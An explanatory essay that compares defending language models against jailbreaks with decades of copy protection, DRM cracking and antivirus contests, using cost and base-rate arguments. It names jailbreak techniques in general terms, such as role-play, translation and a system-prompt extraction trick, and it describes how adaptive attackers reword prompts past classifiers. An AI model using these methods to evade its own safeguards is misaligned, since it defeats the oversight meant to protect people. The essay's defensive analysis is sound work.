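# What spam, malware, copy protection and fraud predict about defending language models against jailbreaks

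## Jailbreaks, safeguards and what decides a security contest

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a language model that gets past the safeguards meant to stop it from giving harmful help. A language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes in a text called the prompt and produces a reply. Developers train these models to answer almost anything, and then to refuse a small set of requests, such as those for help with malware or chemical weapons. A jailbreaker keeps the purpose of a forbidden request but changes its form until the model no longer refuses.

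A harmless example shows how a jailbreak works. Companies that build a chatbot on a language model give it standing instructions, called the system prompt, and some tell it to keep them secret. The chatbot refuses a user who asks for these instructions, but may reveal them all if the user then asks it to translate everything above this line into French. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, publishes its own system prompts and doesn't try to prevent such tricks. Attackers with worse aims use similar methods. Kumari, in *Explained*, lists role-play, coded language, odd spellings, translation, and conversations that begin innocently and drift towards the forbidden subject.

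*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, formally defines a successful jailbreak. Let H be a harmful request that the model M would refuse. The attacker applies a transformation T and sends T(H) instead, and the model replies with M(T(H)). The jailbreak succeeds if a judge, human or automatic, finds that the reply fulfils H. The judge compares the reply with H rather than T(H) because the rewording may have hidden what the attacker wanted, so a reply that fulfils only the reworded request doesn't count. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test of leading models by the non-profit FAR.AI, used a similar rule. Its human labellers counted a reply as a jailbreak if it supplied specific, usable steps, whether it opened with an apology or with "Sure".

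Jailbreaks differ greatly in reach. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about the Claude model of that name, distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which unlock only what the safeguards block out of caution, from narrow harmful ones, which unlock one specific harmful behaviour. A universal jailbreak works for most harmful requests in a whole domain, such as biology or hacking. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a press release from Timm and colleagues' organisation, likens such a jailbreak to "a reusable key". Timm and colleagues set the threshold at 75% of the test requests in a domain, so the same technique must succeed on at least 54 of the 72 requests.

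People compare jailbreaking with older security contests because it follows a familiar pattern, in which someone builds a barrier, someone else gets round it, and the builder mends the gap. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) argues that training models against jailbreaks is a cat-and-mouse game of a kind long known in cybersecurity, in which developers patch a particular attack and leave many similar ones open. A spam filter, like a screen on a language model, has to judge text whose author wants it to pass. Copy protection (also called digital rights management, or DRM) puts technical locks on films, music and games. A lock on a film has to fail only once before copies circulate, and a working jailbreak can spread in the same way because it is often a piece of text that anyone can paste. Security people call this "break once, run everywhere". Software flaws are a third parallel,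 though Anthropic says that they are more straightforward to find and patch than jailbreaks, even if no software is free of them.

### The layers a request passes through

Safeguards are all the measures around a model that are meant to prevent misuse. A hosted model runs on its developer's own servers, so the developer controls the systems that every request goes through. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. Its developer can't update or monitor the downloaded copies, and the only safeguards that come with them are those trained into the parameters. A request to a hosted model reaches its safeguards roughly in this order.

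Account checks are the first layer of defence, where the developer can ask who is sending the request and what that person is allowed to do. In June 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model as Fable 5, which has strong safeguards and is for general use, and as Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and is for a small group of trusted partners doing defensive security work. When a developer knows little about its users, the later layers have to be stricter. Anthropic expects to block penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a client's systems) on Fable 5 until it is better able to limit access only to people it knows to be legitimate.

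Next, a program called an input classifier reads the prompt and either allows or blocks it. Communications of the ACM's *Protecting LLMs from Jailbreaks* gives the example that Claude will answer questions about mustard but not about mustard gas. Adding a filter after release costs far less than retraining the model, as Quanta Magazine explains, but the filter has to be smaller and faster than the model it guards. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and her colleagues saw that this difference creates a weakness, because an attacker can disguise a harmful request so that the filter misses it but the larger model understands it and can act on it.

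If the prompt passes, it reaches the model, which developers have fine-tuned (trained further on curated examples) to refuse harmful requests. Xu and colleagues note that this training adds very little overhead per request, since the resistance is in the model's own parameters, but that developers must repeat it for each new model. While the model composes its reply, the developer can also monitor its intermediate reasoning or internal signals. Timm and colleagues recommend monitoring both, because unsafe compliance may show there before it shows in the answer, especially when the attacker has asked for the answer in code.

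An output classifier then reads the reply, often together with the request, and can catch harmful text even when the question looked innocent. On Fable 5, when a classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and a less capable model, Opus 4.8, takes over. Finally, the developer reviews logs hours or days later. This is too late to stop the exchanges under review, but it can reveal patterns across many exchanges, and the developer can then close accounts or retrain the classifiers. Some papers divide the sequence more finely. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), for example, adds separate stages for rewriting the prompt before the model reads it and revising the reply before the user reads it.

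The argument for layering defenses is that an attack has to get through every layer. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, tested jailbreaks against the whole pipeline of model and filters. Nearly every technique could be detected by at least one filter, and they suspect that earlier studies overestimated how well the attacks work in practice. But a developer who ran every filter to get that coverage would also block every harmless request that any of them wrongly flagged. Xin and colleagues also find that the balance between catching attacks and sparing ordinary users could be improved.

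An adaptive attacker studies the defence in place and changes the attack to suit it. On a hosted model, the attacker can do this without inside access by sending a prompt, seeing the refusal, altering the prompt and trying again. Timm and colleagues' test excluded methods that search in this way against a live model. They say these methods are powerful but often more complex and expensive. Stopping a fixed list of attacks is therefore an easier test for a defence than stopping an adaptive attacker.

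### Costs, gains and the lifetime of a break

Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has published a proof that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt exists that makes the model disregard them. According to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026), the proof gives attackers no method for finding that prompt. If the proof is correct, it rules out a perfect defence but does not establish how difficult a break must be. Vassilev says defenders should aim to make finding new exploits take more resources than attackers have. Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic, quoted in Communications of the ACM, also considers how much effort a jailbreak takes, because requiring enough effort "deters a lot of people".

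Five quantities make that idea usable for any security contest, whether over films, payment cards or language models.

*Discovery cost* is what an attacker spends in hours, skill, access fees and lost accounts to find a working break the first time. Timm and colleagues estimated it in dollars for universal jailbreaks and found differences of more than a hundredfold between leading models. Attackers who copy a published break avoid this cost.

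*Per-use cost* is the effort and resources an attacker needs each time they reuse a known break. It is high for a jailbreak that needs an expert to steer the conversation and retry, and almost zero for one that works when pasted. It can be much lower than the cost of finding the break, since months of specialist work may yield a prompt that a novice can use. Anthropic separates the two costs in its draft scale for rating jailbreaks, where it scores the effort of use assuming the attacker already has the jailbreak.

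The *lifetime of a break* is the time from its first use until the defender closes it. Publicity tends to shorten it. The Indian Express' *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* reports that some people spread their jailbreaks across the internet, while others keep theirs private so that companies will not close the loophole. Timm and colleagues expect prompts copied word for word from public sources to work less well, because developers patch the exact attacks that circulate widely. The mechanism behind a prompt carries over into new wording, so it can keep working after the original prompt is blocked. A lifetime figure therefore means little unless the reader knows whether it measures the prompt or the mechanism.

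The *attacker's gain per success* is what one successful use brings compared with what the attacker could have had without it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, bases its own rating scheme on this comparison. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* illustrates the comparison with attacks that knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic. The black market already sells such attacks, so a jailbreak that only produces an equally good one brings the attacker little.

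The last quantity is the *harm the defender can tolerate*. A mail provider can let some advertisements through, but a developer guarding against help with biological weapons may be unwilling to accept even one successful jailbreak. Tolerance can also vary within a single product. Anthropic aims to stop Fable 5 from writing ransomware but lets it do much of the routine work of finding known kinds of flaws in code.

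An attack is profitable as long as the gain from each use exceeds the per-use cost plus that use's share of the discovery cost. If the attack works only for a short time, the discovery cost is spread over fewer uses. A defender can therefore make attacks unprofitable without making them impossible, by raising either cost, closing breaks sooner, or reducing the gain from a successful attack.

### Four possible outcomes

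Attackers and defenders rarely stop altogether, so an outcome here means a pattern that lasts for years.

In a *stable advantage*, such as the equilibrium Vassilev hopes for would be, attackers keep adapting but defenders keep the harm low. In a *managed loss*, the defender accepts a steady level of successful attacks because stopping more would cost more than it saves. This requires harm that the defender can count and absorb. In an *endless patch cycle*, someone finds a flaw, attackers exploit it, the defender releases a fix, users install it, and the process repeats with another flaw. Neither side gains a lasting lead, and most of the harm occurs between the exploit and the installation of the fix. In a *collapse of the defence*, the barrier no longer changes what attackers can do because the means of breaking it are widely available and take little money or effort to use. The defender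 then either drops the barrier or keeps it for some other purpose.

Defenders who hold a stable advantage also patch constantly, so patching alone does not identify the third outcome. The two outcomes differ in whether each round of patching makes the next break harder. Vassilev recommends constant testing by friendly attackers, continuous updates and quick recovery from successful attacks. This method is a patch cycle, but he hopes it will produce a stable advantage. The outcome of a single contest may also differ by attacker, if a barrier stops amateurs but not a state.

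### Why rare attacks make filtering hard

A defender who can tolerate very little harm will want a strict classifier, but the rarer the attacks are, the more legitimate requests a strict classifier wrongly flags for each attack it catches. Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are malicious, and the classifier catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It catches 99 malicious requests and wrongly flags 9,999 legitimate ones.

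| | Malicious | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
| Passed | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,098 flags, 99 (about 1%) are right. The other 9,999 are false positives, legitimate requests that the classifier blocked. Anyone who expects most flags from a "99% accurate" classifier to be right because they overlook how rare attacks are commits the base-rate fallacy.

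Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about programs that watch computer networks for break-ins. He found that, under reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate is what limits such a detector. The table shows the same limit. Catching the one missed attack would add only one correct flag. For half of the flags to be right, the false ones would have to fall from 9,999 to 99, or about one innocent request in 10,000. The problem also appears when attacks are more common than one in 10,000. In an example from *Intrusion Detection*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, 1% of the traffic is hostile and the detector is right 90% of the time, yet about 92% of the alarms are false.

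*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the resulting dilemma, in which acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring the alarms makes the detector useless. One way out is to check flagged requests again. If the 10,098 flagged requests go to a second classifier with the same error rates, and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, about 98 malicious and 100 innocent requests remain, so about half of the flags are now right. Log review can similarly help distinguish malicious accounts from ordinary ones. A user who sends twenty malicious requests would collect about twenty flags, while an ordinary user who sends twenty innocent ones would collect an average of 0.2.

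In practice, classifier errors are rarely independent. If one classifier flags a security engineer's legitimate questions, a second tends to flag them too, and both tend to do so again the next day. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably benign. It calls this band the safety margin, and made it wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifier therefore tends to unlock only harmless requests, but the margin also blocks users who make those requests in good faith.

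The example also assumes that the malicious requests stay the same, but an adaptive attacker rewords a blocked request until one version falls into the 1% that the classifier misses. If each version had an independent one-in-a-hundred chance, this search, the discovery cost, would take a hundred attempts on average, and the roughly 99 flags along the way would give the account checks and the log review evidence to use. Once a wording has worked, it will usually work again, for its finder and for anyone who has a copy, until the defender learns of it and blocks it.

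## Copy protection and DRM since 1980

A company that sells a film on disc wants its customers to watch the film but not copy it. It therefore encrypts the film so that only someone with the right key can view it. Encryption normally protects a message from an outsider who intercepts it, but here the paying customer is also the person the company suspects. The customer's player must hold both the encrypted film and the key to show the film. Cryptography Engineering's *Cryptographic obfuscation and ‘unhackable’ software* (2014) makes the same point about partly encrypted software, since the decryption keys "must ship with the program so it can actually be run".

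The seller can split the key into pieces, hide it in confusing code or seal it in a chip. Each method makes the key harder to find, but the attacker has the device at home and can fail many times without the seller noticing. Someone trying to jailbreak a downloaded open-weight model has the same privacy, whereas the provider of a hosted model can monitor attempts.

### From floppy disks to high-definition discs

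In the early 1980s programs for home computers came on floppy disks, which anyone with a disk drive could copy in minutes. Publishers responded by putting deliberate errors on the original disks, or by writing data where the standard copying commands did not read it, and the program would not start unless it found these irregularities. Other companies then sold copying programs, such as Locksmith and Copy II Plus for the Apple II, which reproduced the raw pattern on the disk, irregularities included. Once these companies had worked out how to defeat the protection, their customers could copy the disks without any skill.

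Weak copy protection did limited damage in those years because copies travelled slowly. *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a 2002 paper by Biddle, England and two other Microsoft engineers, describes how friends passed disks and tapes by hand or by post, so a copy could take days or weeks to arrive. Copy protection also annoyed paying customers. Programs that needed a dongle (a plug-in device that proves the user has a licence) lost sales to unprotected rivals, and some users refused to upgrade to copy-protected versions. Most large publishers of business software gave up disk protection in the second half of the 1980s.

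Film studios protected DVDs with the Content Scramble System, or CSS. Each licensed manufacturer received its own player key, and each disc carried several hundred copies of the disc's key, each encrypted with a different player key. If a player key leaked, the studios could leave its copy off future discs. In October 1999 Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two anonymous partners released DeCSS, a small program that unlocked DVDs. They had a player key from a software player whose maker had not hidden it properly. Other programmers then studied CSS and found the cipher so weak that they could calculate the remaining player keys, so withdrawing the leaked one would have achieved nothing. The studios could not switch to a better cipher either, because the players already in people's homes could not have read the new discs.

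A US court ordered the hacker magazine *2600* to take DeCSS down. Biddle and colleagues report that the code still spread through websites, newsgroups and even T-shirts, although American law had made it a crime to develop such tools. They also report that DVDs sold better than the industry had hoped, so the failure of the copy protection did not ruin the DVD business.

CSS is their model case of a scheme that is weak against "break-once, break everywhere", their name for break once, run everywhere. They call a scheme weak if what someone learns by breaking one player also breaks all the others of its kind, and strong if that knowledge is useless elsewhere. The Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten used a similar phrase, "break once, infringe anywhere", on his blog Freedom to Tinker (2002), but he was describing the copying of films, where one unlocked copy is enough even if every player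 has to be broken separately. Language models have both problems, since a user can pass on the answer as well as the prompt.

The record industry tried to protect the content itself. The Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a consortium of record companies and electronics firms, planned to hide an inaudible watermark in recordings. Players would detect the watermark and apply its copying restrictions. In September 2000, SDMI invited the public to remove its watermarks from sample recordings and offered up to $10,000. Contestants had about three weeks and could submit altered recordings to an online service that told them whether they had succeeded. Felten's group announced that it had defeated all four watermarks. It turned down the prize, which would have required confidentiality, and planned to present a paper on its methods in April 2001. The group withdrew the paper after the record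 industry warned of legal action in a letter. It then went to court for the right to publish and presented the work that August. SDMI's watermarks never became a standard.

Biddle and colleagues explain why a better watermark would probably not have saved the plan. Simple changes to a recording could remove the marks they knew of, and Freedom to Tinker reports that a speaker at a DRM workshop described a simple attack that apparently worked against essentially all the leading methods. The detectors would typically have shared one secret key, which would not have stayed secret for long. Every customer would also have owned a detector, so attackers could have checked at home whether the mark was gone.

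The designers of AACS, the scheme for high-definition discs that appeared in 2006, had learned from CSS to make keys replaceable. Every new disc carried a block of data from which all players except the revoked ones could work out the key. When someone leaked a key, the licensing body could exclude it from later discs and make the owners of the affected software player install an update. Early in 2007 a member of an internet forum posted a key that opened every disc issued until then. The licensing body demanded that websites remove it, which led thousands of users to repost it, and then revoked it for discs due in May. People claimed to have the replacement key about a week before those discs reached the shops. The licensing body had to keep issuing patches as new keys leaked, and the old key could still open discs already sold.

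### The darknet argument

Biddle and colleagues had predicted trouble of this kind in 2002. By "the darknet" they did not mean today's hidden websites but all the ways in which people share copies, from home-burnt discs to file-sharing programs. Their argument has three premises:

1. Any widely distributed work will reach some users in a form they can copy.
2. Users will copy a work if they can and if it interests them.
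3. Fast connections link the users to one another.

The premise about leaks is that a work sold to millions of practically anonymous people will reach a few experts, and one of them will defeat the lock even if the average customer can't. An insider may also leak the work before it is locked. The premise doesn't cover military and industrial secrets, which few people hold. The premise about copying depends on price and effort. The paper said in 2002 that only very determined or price-sensitive people would download a film they could rent for a few dollars. The premise about fast connections was only partly true at the time, when most users still had telephone modems, but has become steadily truer since.

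If all three hold, one leaked copy reaches everyone who wants it, and the strength of the protection on other copies hardly matters. The paper describes two extremes. If copies could travel instantly to everyone interested, even sophisticated DRM would be useless. If people shared only within small, isolated groups, even a scheme as weak as CSS would work very well, because each group would need its own expert to break it. Between these extremes, the value of protection depends on how fast copies spread.

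A darknet needs a supply of works, a network, playback devices, a way to search and storage, and a defender can attack any of these. DRM targets the supply, and compulsory watermark detectors would have targeted the playback devices. Legal action focused mainly on search, with some success. Napster, the service that made file sharing popular in 1999, kept a central index of its users' files, and when courts made it police that index, its users left. Biddle and colleagues expected sharing to continue after such defeats by moving into overlapping circles of friends, with better equipment than the circles of the 1980s had.

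"The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution" advises companies that compete with the darknet to offer convenience and low prices. Copy protection makes the paid copy less useful than the free one, so strengthening it may even reduce sales.

The premise about leaks, that some expert will break the lock, doesn't specify how long this will take, which weakens the argument. Biddle and colleagues themselves observe that existing DRM systems typically held for months to years, although they attribute this to the fact that most of them protected uninteresting content. How long the lock holds is important to a seller who earns most of the money in the first few weeks.

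### What the theorem about obfuscation proves

If the player must hold the key, a programmer can try to hide it by scrambling the player's code, which is called obfuscation. In 2001, Boaz Barak and six colleagues proved that no method of obfuscation can work for every program.

They first had to define successful obfuscation, and Barak gives the definition in a later essay for non-specialists. With some programs, a person who can only enter inputs and read outputs cannot work out the source code. An obfuscator succeeds if, for every such program, a hacker who has the scrambled code cannot reconstruct the source code either.

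The proof uses a program that no obfuscator can protect. A simplified version contains two long random passwords, A and B. If the user enters A, it outputs B. If the user enters another program, it runs that program on A and, if the result is B, prints its own original source code. Someone who can only send inputs has almost no chance of guessing A, or of writing a program that passes the test. But someone who has a scrambled copy can feed the copy to itself. An obfuscator must not change what a program does, so the copy still outputs B when given A. It therefore passes the test and prints the original source code.

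The theorem has limited implications because hardly anyone would write such a program for any other purpose. No obfuscator protects all programs, but one might still protect a particular program, such as a film player. The Slashdot contributor sl956 overstated the result in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* by calling it mathematical proof that software-only DRM on a PC is impossible.

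Barak criticizes commercial obfuscation for having only "fuzzy security". Someone invents a method and makes vague claims for it, an industry adopts it, a hacker breaks it, and the inventor adjusts it and hopes the new version holds. Without an exact statement of what the method guarantees, nobody can prove or refute claims about its security. Testing doesn't help much, because it shows how a program behaves with ordinary users, whereas a hacker deliberately picks strange inputs that the testers did not think of. Refusal training in language models fits Barak's description of fuzzy security rather well.

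Barak and his co-authors also proposed a weaker goal that their theorem does not rule out, indistinguishability obfuscation. An obfuscator O meets this goal if, for any two programs C₀ and C₁ of the same size that give the same output for every input, no feasible test can tell O(C₀) from O(C₁). According to *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026), Goldwasser and Rothblum showed in 2007 that an efficient obfuscator of this kind hides as much as any obfuscator can. For years every construction rested on mathematical assumptions that its inventors had made up for the purpose, and other researchers broke several of them. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, gave a construction that needs only four assumptions, all with a long history of study. The size of the obfuscated program was another obstacle. One line of constructions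 turned a formula of size s into a program whose size grew as s to the power of 10.92, later improved to s⁵. At s⁵, ignoring constant factors, a formula with 1,000 parts becomes a program with 10¹⁵. Later constructions roughly double the program's size and add an overhead that depends on such things as the length of the input.

Even perfect obfuscation, which would hide the key, couldn't stop someone from recording a film as it plays on a screen. Biddle and colleagues therefore thought that software was easier to protect than films or music. A program only needs to resist changes to the code that checks for a licence, not keep a secret.

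### Denuvo and the value of a delay

The best-known lock of that kind is Denuvo, which has protected PC games since 2014 and now belongs to the security company Irdeto. It ties each copy of a game to the buyer's computer and keeps checking the hardware while the game runs. Earlier games only checked that the original CD was in the drive. A person of moderate skill could get around that check in an afternoon, according to Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass*. Removing Denuvo took rare expertise and sometimes months of work on a single game.

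William Volckmann, a research associate at the University of North Carolina, estimated what this delay was worth. His sample was 86 Denuvo-protected games released on Steam, the main online shop for PC games, between September 2014 and the end of 2022 (KitGuru, *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*). He had no sales figures, so he inferred sales from the number of user reviews and players (Slashdot, *The True Cost of Game Piracy*).

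Comparing cracked with uncracked games would be misleading if crackers chose the most popular ones. Volckmann therefore tested whether a game's characteristics, such as its review scores, predicted how soon it would be cracked, and found that they did not. He concluded that the timing was close to random, so he used still-uncracked games to estimate what a cracked game would otherwise have earned.

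A crack in the first week after release cost about 20% of total revenue, one after six weeks about 5%, and one after twelve weeks close to zero. On these figures, a publisher whose game would earn $10 million uncracked saves about $1.5 million if Denuvo delays the crack from the first week until after the sixth. Heise's *Games* gives an average revenue loss of 15% and a median of 20%. Volckmann saw little reason to keep Denuvo for more than three months. Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly* cites the technical side effects that players resent.

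The estimate is uncertain because reviews and player counts track sales only roughly, and crackers may have chosen their targets by something that Volckmann did not measure. Every game in the sample had Denuvo, so the estimate also leaves out customers who avoid protected games altogether. The pattern is still plausible, because a crack can only displace sales that have not yet happened. It also shows how a defence can be profitable even though it eventually fails. A cracked game stays cracked, so the publisher is paying for the time before the first crack.

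In early 2026 that time shrank to hours. A group called DenuvOwO used a hypervisor, a program that runs beneath the operating system and normally lets one machine run several virtual computers, to intercept Denuvo's queries to the processor and return the results a legitimate copy would get. The group could leave the game's code largely unchanged and adapt the same method to one game after another. TorrentFreak's *Game Pirates Beat Denuvo with Hypervisor Bypasses* reports that pirates bypassed the protection on *Resident Evil Requiem* within hours of its release, and on *Crimson Desert* and *Life is Strange: Reunion* the day they were released. Maruccia's *Denuvo may have reached the end* reports that pirates by then had a crack or a bypass for every known Denuvo game on the PC except a few virtual-reality titles.

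The bypass made it easier to get around the protection on each new game, but made playing the game more difficult and risky. Players must switch off most of Windows' low-level security features and then give a pirate's program full control of the computer. Tom's Hardware considers this a very bad idea. A cracker known as Voices38 continued to remove Denuvo from games entirely, which takes longer but spares players these risks.

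Publishers have not obviously suffered yet. *Resident Evil Requiem* sold five million copies in five days, according to *Denuvo removed from Resident Evil Requiem, improving performance over hypervisor-based crack* (Maruccia, 2026). That doesn't refute Volckmann, because nobody knows how many copies the game would have sold without the bypass. If piracy reduced its sales by 20%, it would otherwise have sold 6.25 million.

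Irdeto has promised updated versions of the affected games. HotHardware's *DRM War Escalates as Hackers Crack Denuvo in All Single-Player Games* also mentions an unconfirmed report that some games may have to check in with a server every 14 days, which would inconvenience paying customers as well. In September 2026 Irdeto sued Voices38 (VGC, *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games*, 2026). *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an* (Sobiraj, 2026) adds that Irdeto wants the court's help to identify Voices38. DenuvOwO reportedly shut down within days, and TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026) reports that a member had cited legal action as a concern. The lawsuit may slow the next bypass if few people have the skill to make one, but it cannot remove those already in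 circulation.

### Locks that held for longer

The studios could not change a DVD player's copy protection after the player was sold, and they could not stop computers from playing decrypted copies of films. Some other sellers could do one of these things, or never gave buyers the whole product.

Satellite broadcasters send the same encrypted signal to millions of homes, where a smart card in each receiver unlocks the channels that the household has paid for. Pirates sold altered cards that unlocked every channel. Because the cards accepted updates over the signal, broadcasters could use it to disable altered ones. In January 2001, a week before the Super Bowl, the American broadcaster DirecTV sent a command that permanently disabled many altered cards, and over the following years it moved its subscribers to new cards. Broadcasters also changed the signal's encryption keys every few seconds,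 so pirates had to keep obtaining new keys. Paying subscribers could still record a programme and share it, which in 2002 took a video-capture card costing about $100. But the broadcasters were protecting access to a live service, and a recording is a poor substitute for watching a match live.

Console makers control the machine that plays the games. Microsoft's Xbox One, released in 2013, held for more than twelve years, according to Pure Xbox's *The day has finally arrived* (2026). In March 2026 the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen demonstrated what TechSpot (2026) calls the first public, reproducible breach of its hardware defences. According to an account quoted in Schneier's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026), he first had to build new tools to observe what was happening inside the machine. He then made the processor's voltage collapse for an instant at two exact moments during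 startup. One collapse made the chip skip the step that sets up its memory protection, and the other diverted it to data under his control.

Microsoft cannot patch this flaw, because the code that starts the console is fixed in the silicon. But TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* (2026) describes the attack as impractical for widespread use, and the attack works only on the original model. The method is now public, but each user still has to tamper with a console's electronics, whereas a DeCSS user only had to run a program. A copied game is also of little use on an unmodified console. Microsoft had already replaced the Xbox One with a new generation in 2020, so the protection lasted beyond the console's main commercial life.

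Online services can keep part of the product on the seller's own machines. A multiplayer game's world runs on the company's servers, so a pirate who copies the customer's program gets only part of the game and has to rebuild the rest or do without it. Streamed films and music still have to reach the customer as picture and sound, and pirated copies of streamed films circulate as copies of DVDs did. Streaming mostly weakened the motive for copying, by offering a large catalogue for a modest monthly fee. Apple had already dropped copy protection from the songs in its iTunes store in 2009 and kept selling them. A hosted language model resembles both the multiplayer game and the streamed film, because the developer keeps the model but cannot take back an answer once the user has it.

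## Antivirus software against malware since 1987

Like copy protection, antivirus software runs on a machine that its maker doesn't control, but the machine's owner wants it to work. Owners accept updates willingly, so an antivirus company can change its product every day, which film studios could not do with DVD players. Malware (any program written to do harm) also has to get past the defence on each new machine, whereas a game's copy protection only has to be cracked once. Attackers can still practise in private on their own copy of the antivirus program.

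The best-known early malware was the virus. In *Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1987) defined it as a program that infects other programs by changing them to include a possibly altered copy of itself. He had built his first in eight hours in 1983, as an experiment for a security seminar. In five trials on a shared Unix computer, the virus gave him full control of the system in under an hour each time, and once in under five minutes. The administrators then banned further experiments.

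### Why no program can detect every virus

Cohen also proved that a perfect virus detector cannot exist. His proof assumes that there is one and derives a contradiction:

1. Suppose a program D can examine any program and always correctly report "virus" or "not a virus".
2. Someone can then write a program C that contains D, runs it on C itself, and does the opposite of what D reports.
3. If D reports "virus", C infects nothing. C is therefore not a virus, and D is wrong.
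4. If D reports "not a virus", C infects another program. C is therefore a virus, and D is wrong again.
5. D is wrong about C in both cases, so no detector is right about every program.

Detectors that watch what a program does, instead of reading its code, face the same problem. A compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, meets Cohen's definition of a virus when it produces a new version of itself, even though it is doing its ordinary job. Viruses use the same system services as legitimate programs, so a detector has to separate legitimate uses of those services from illegitimate ones.

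The proof did not rule out useful antivirus software. Like Barak's theorem about obfuscation, it depends on a program that hardly anyone would write for another purpose. An antivirus company only needs to be right about most of the programs its customers encounter, and it can choose which mistakes to make. If its detector flags C as a virus, the mistake is a false positive on a program that infects nothing.

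Cohen pointed out that for any particular virus, someone can write a detector that catches it, and someone can then write a new virus that evades that detector. His example virus wrote 1234567 on the first line of each file it infected, to avoid infecting the file twice. A scanner could search for that line, but the attacker could then change it to 123456. Cohen expected viruses and defences to keep evolving, with no clear result. The only policy he considered provably safe was to stop sharing programs and data, which few people would accept.

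### From signatures to a new file for every victim

The first commercial antivirus programs, which appeared in 1987, worked much like the search for 1234567. Companies collected viruses and chose a signature for each, a sequence of bytes that occurred in the virus but, they hoped, in no legitimate program. The scanner searched a customer's files for every signature on its list. Signatures made old viruses harder to reuse, because an unchanged copy didn't work against anyone with an up-to-date list. But in the early years updates often came by post on floppy disks, so a known virus could keep spreading for months.

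From 1990, virus writers responded with polymorphic viruses, which change their appearance with each infection. Such a virus encrypts most of its code with a new key in every copy and varies the short routine that decrypts it, so the copies may share no sequence long enough to serve as a signature. Cohen had sketched a simpler version that scattered useless statements through its own code, and he proved that no program can always tell whether two variants of a virus are equivalent. Writing a good mutation routine took skill, but only one attacker needed that skill because the others could reuse the routine. In the early 1990s, a Bulgarian virus writer known as Dark Avenger released one that others could attach to their own viruses.

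An encrypted virus must decrypt itself before it can do anything, so antivirus companies began running suspicious files in an emulator, a simulated computer inside the scanner. Once the virus had decrypted itself there, the scanner searched the simulated memory for an ordinary signature, and one signature again covered all the copies. To get past this, attackers had to write code that detected the emulator, or that did pointless calculations until the scanner stopped the emulation. A scanner can't emulate a file for long, because the user is waiting to open it.

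In the 2000s malware became a business, and criminals made heavy use of packers. A packer compresses or encrypts a program and adds code that unpacks it in memory. Antivirus companies couldn't block all packed files, because legitimate software makers used packers too. Criminals also kept their mutation routines on their own servers and generated a new file for every download. Antivirus researchers could collect the files but could no longer examine the routine that produced them, as they had examined Dark Avenger's. The criminals had to pay for servers and for packers that scanners did not yet recognise, but then each new file cost them almost nothing.

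Some ways of evading scanners also made attacks harder to carry out. *Arms Race*, a 2004 blog post, describes viruses that arrived by email in encrypted zip files, with the password shown as a picture in the message. A scanner on the mail server couldn't open the file, but recipients had to read the password and type it in, and many would not bother. The post argues that good defences push attackers "up the technological ladder" into a more expensive contest, but it assumes that attackers can keep up, and some can't.

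Counts of new malware show how easy it has become to produce a new malicious file. AV-TEST, a German institute that tests antivirus products, registered over 390,000 new malicious programs a day in 2014, according to Security Affairs' *AV-Test statistics 2014*. AV-TEST's *Heightened Threat Scenario* (2019) gives 376,639 a day for 2018. Its *Malware* page now gives over 450,000 a day, including programs that are merely unwanted, and AV-TEST already gave that number in July 2022. The Russian antivirus company Kaspersky counted half a million malicious files a day in 2025, according to its *The number of the year*.

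AV-TEST's daily figure rose by only about 15% between 2014 and 2022, but by 2014 it was already far too large for anyone to study each file by hand. AV-TEST counts files, and thousands of files may be the same malware packed differently. It notes that many samples are active only briefly. A signature that matches one file may arrive after the attacker has stopped using that file.

### Judging files that nobody has seen before

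Scanners therefore needed ways to judge unfamiliar files. Heuristic scanners score each file on suspicious features, such as code that unpacks itself and then tries to change other programs, and block files whose scores pass a threshold. Cohen had suggested something similar in 1987, when he thought defenders might accept many false positives and some missed viruses to catch a large number of viruses. He also warned that an attacker who knew the threshold could stay below it, but a virus that infects files slowly enough to escape notice also spreads more slowly.

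Once antivirus products used heuristics, repacking malware was no longer always enough to evade detection. Attackers had to disguise the suspicious features and test each new build against the leading products. Criminal services such as Scan4You did this testing for a fee, running a customer's file through dozens of scanners without sharing it with the antivirus companies.

False positives limited how strict heuristics could be, because blocking even one essential file can disable a computer. After an update in April 2010, McAfee's antivirus software misidentified a Windows system file as malware and disabled large numbers of Windows XP computers. The error was in a signature, but a heuristic rule can make the same mistake with programs its developers have never seen. Attackers benefit because scanners have to be lenient enough that customers keep them switched on.

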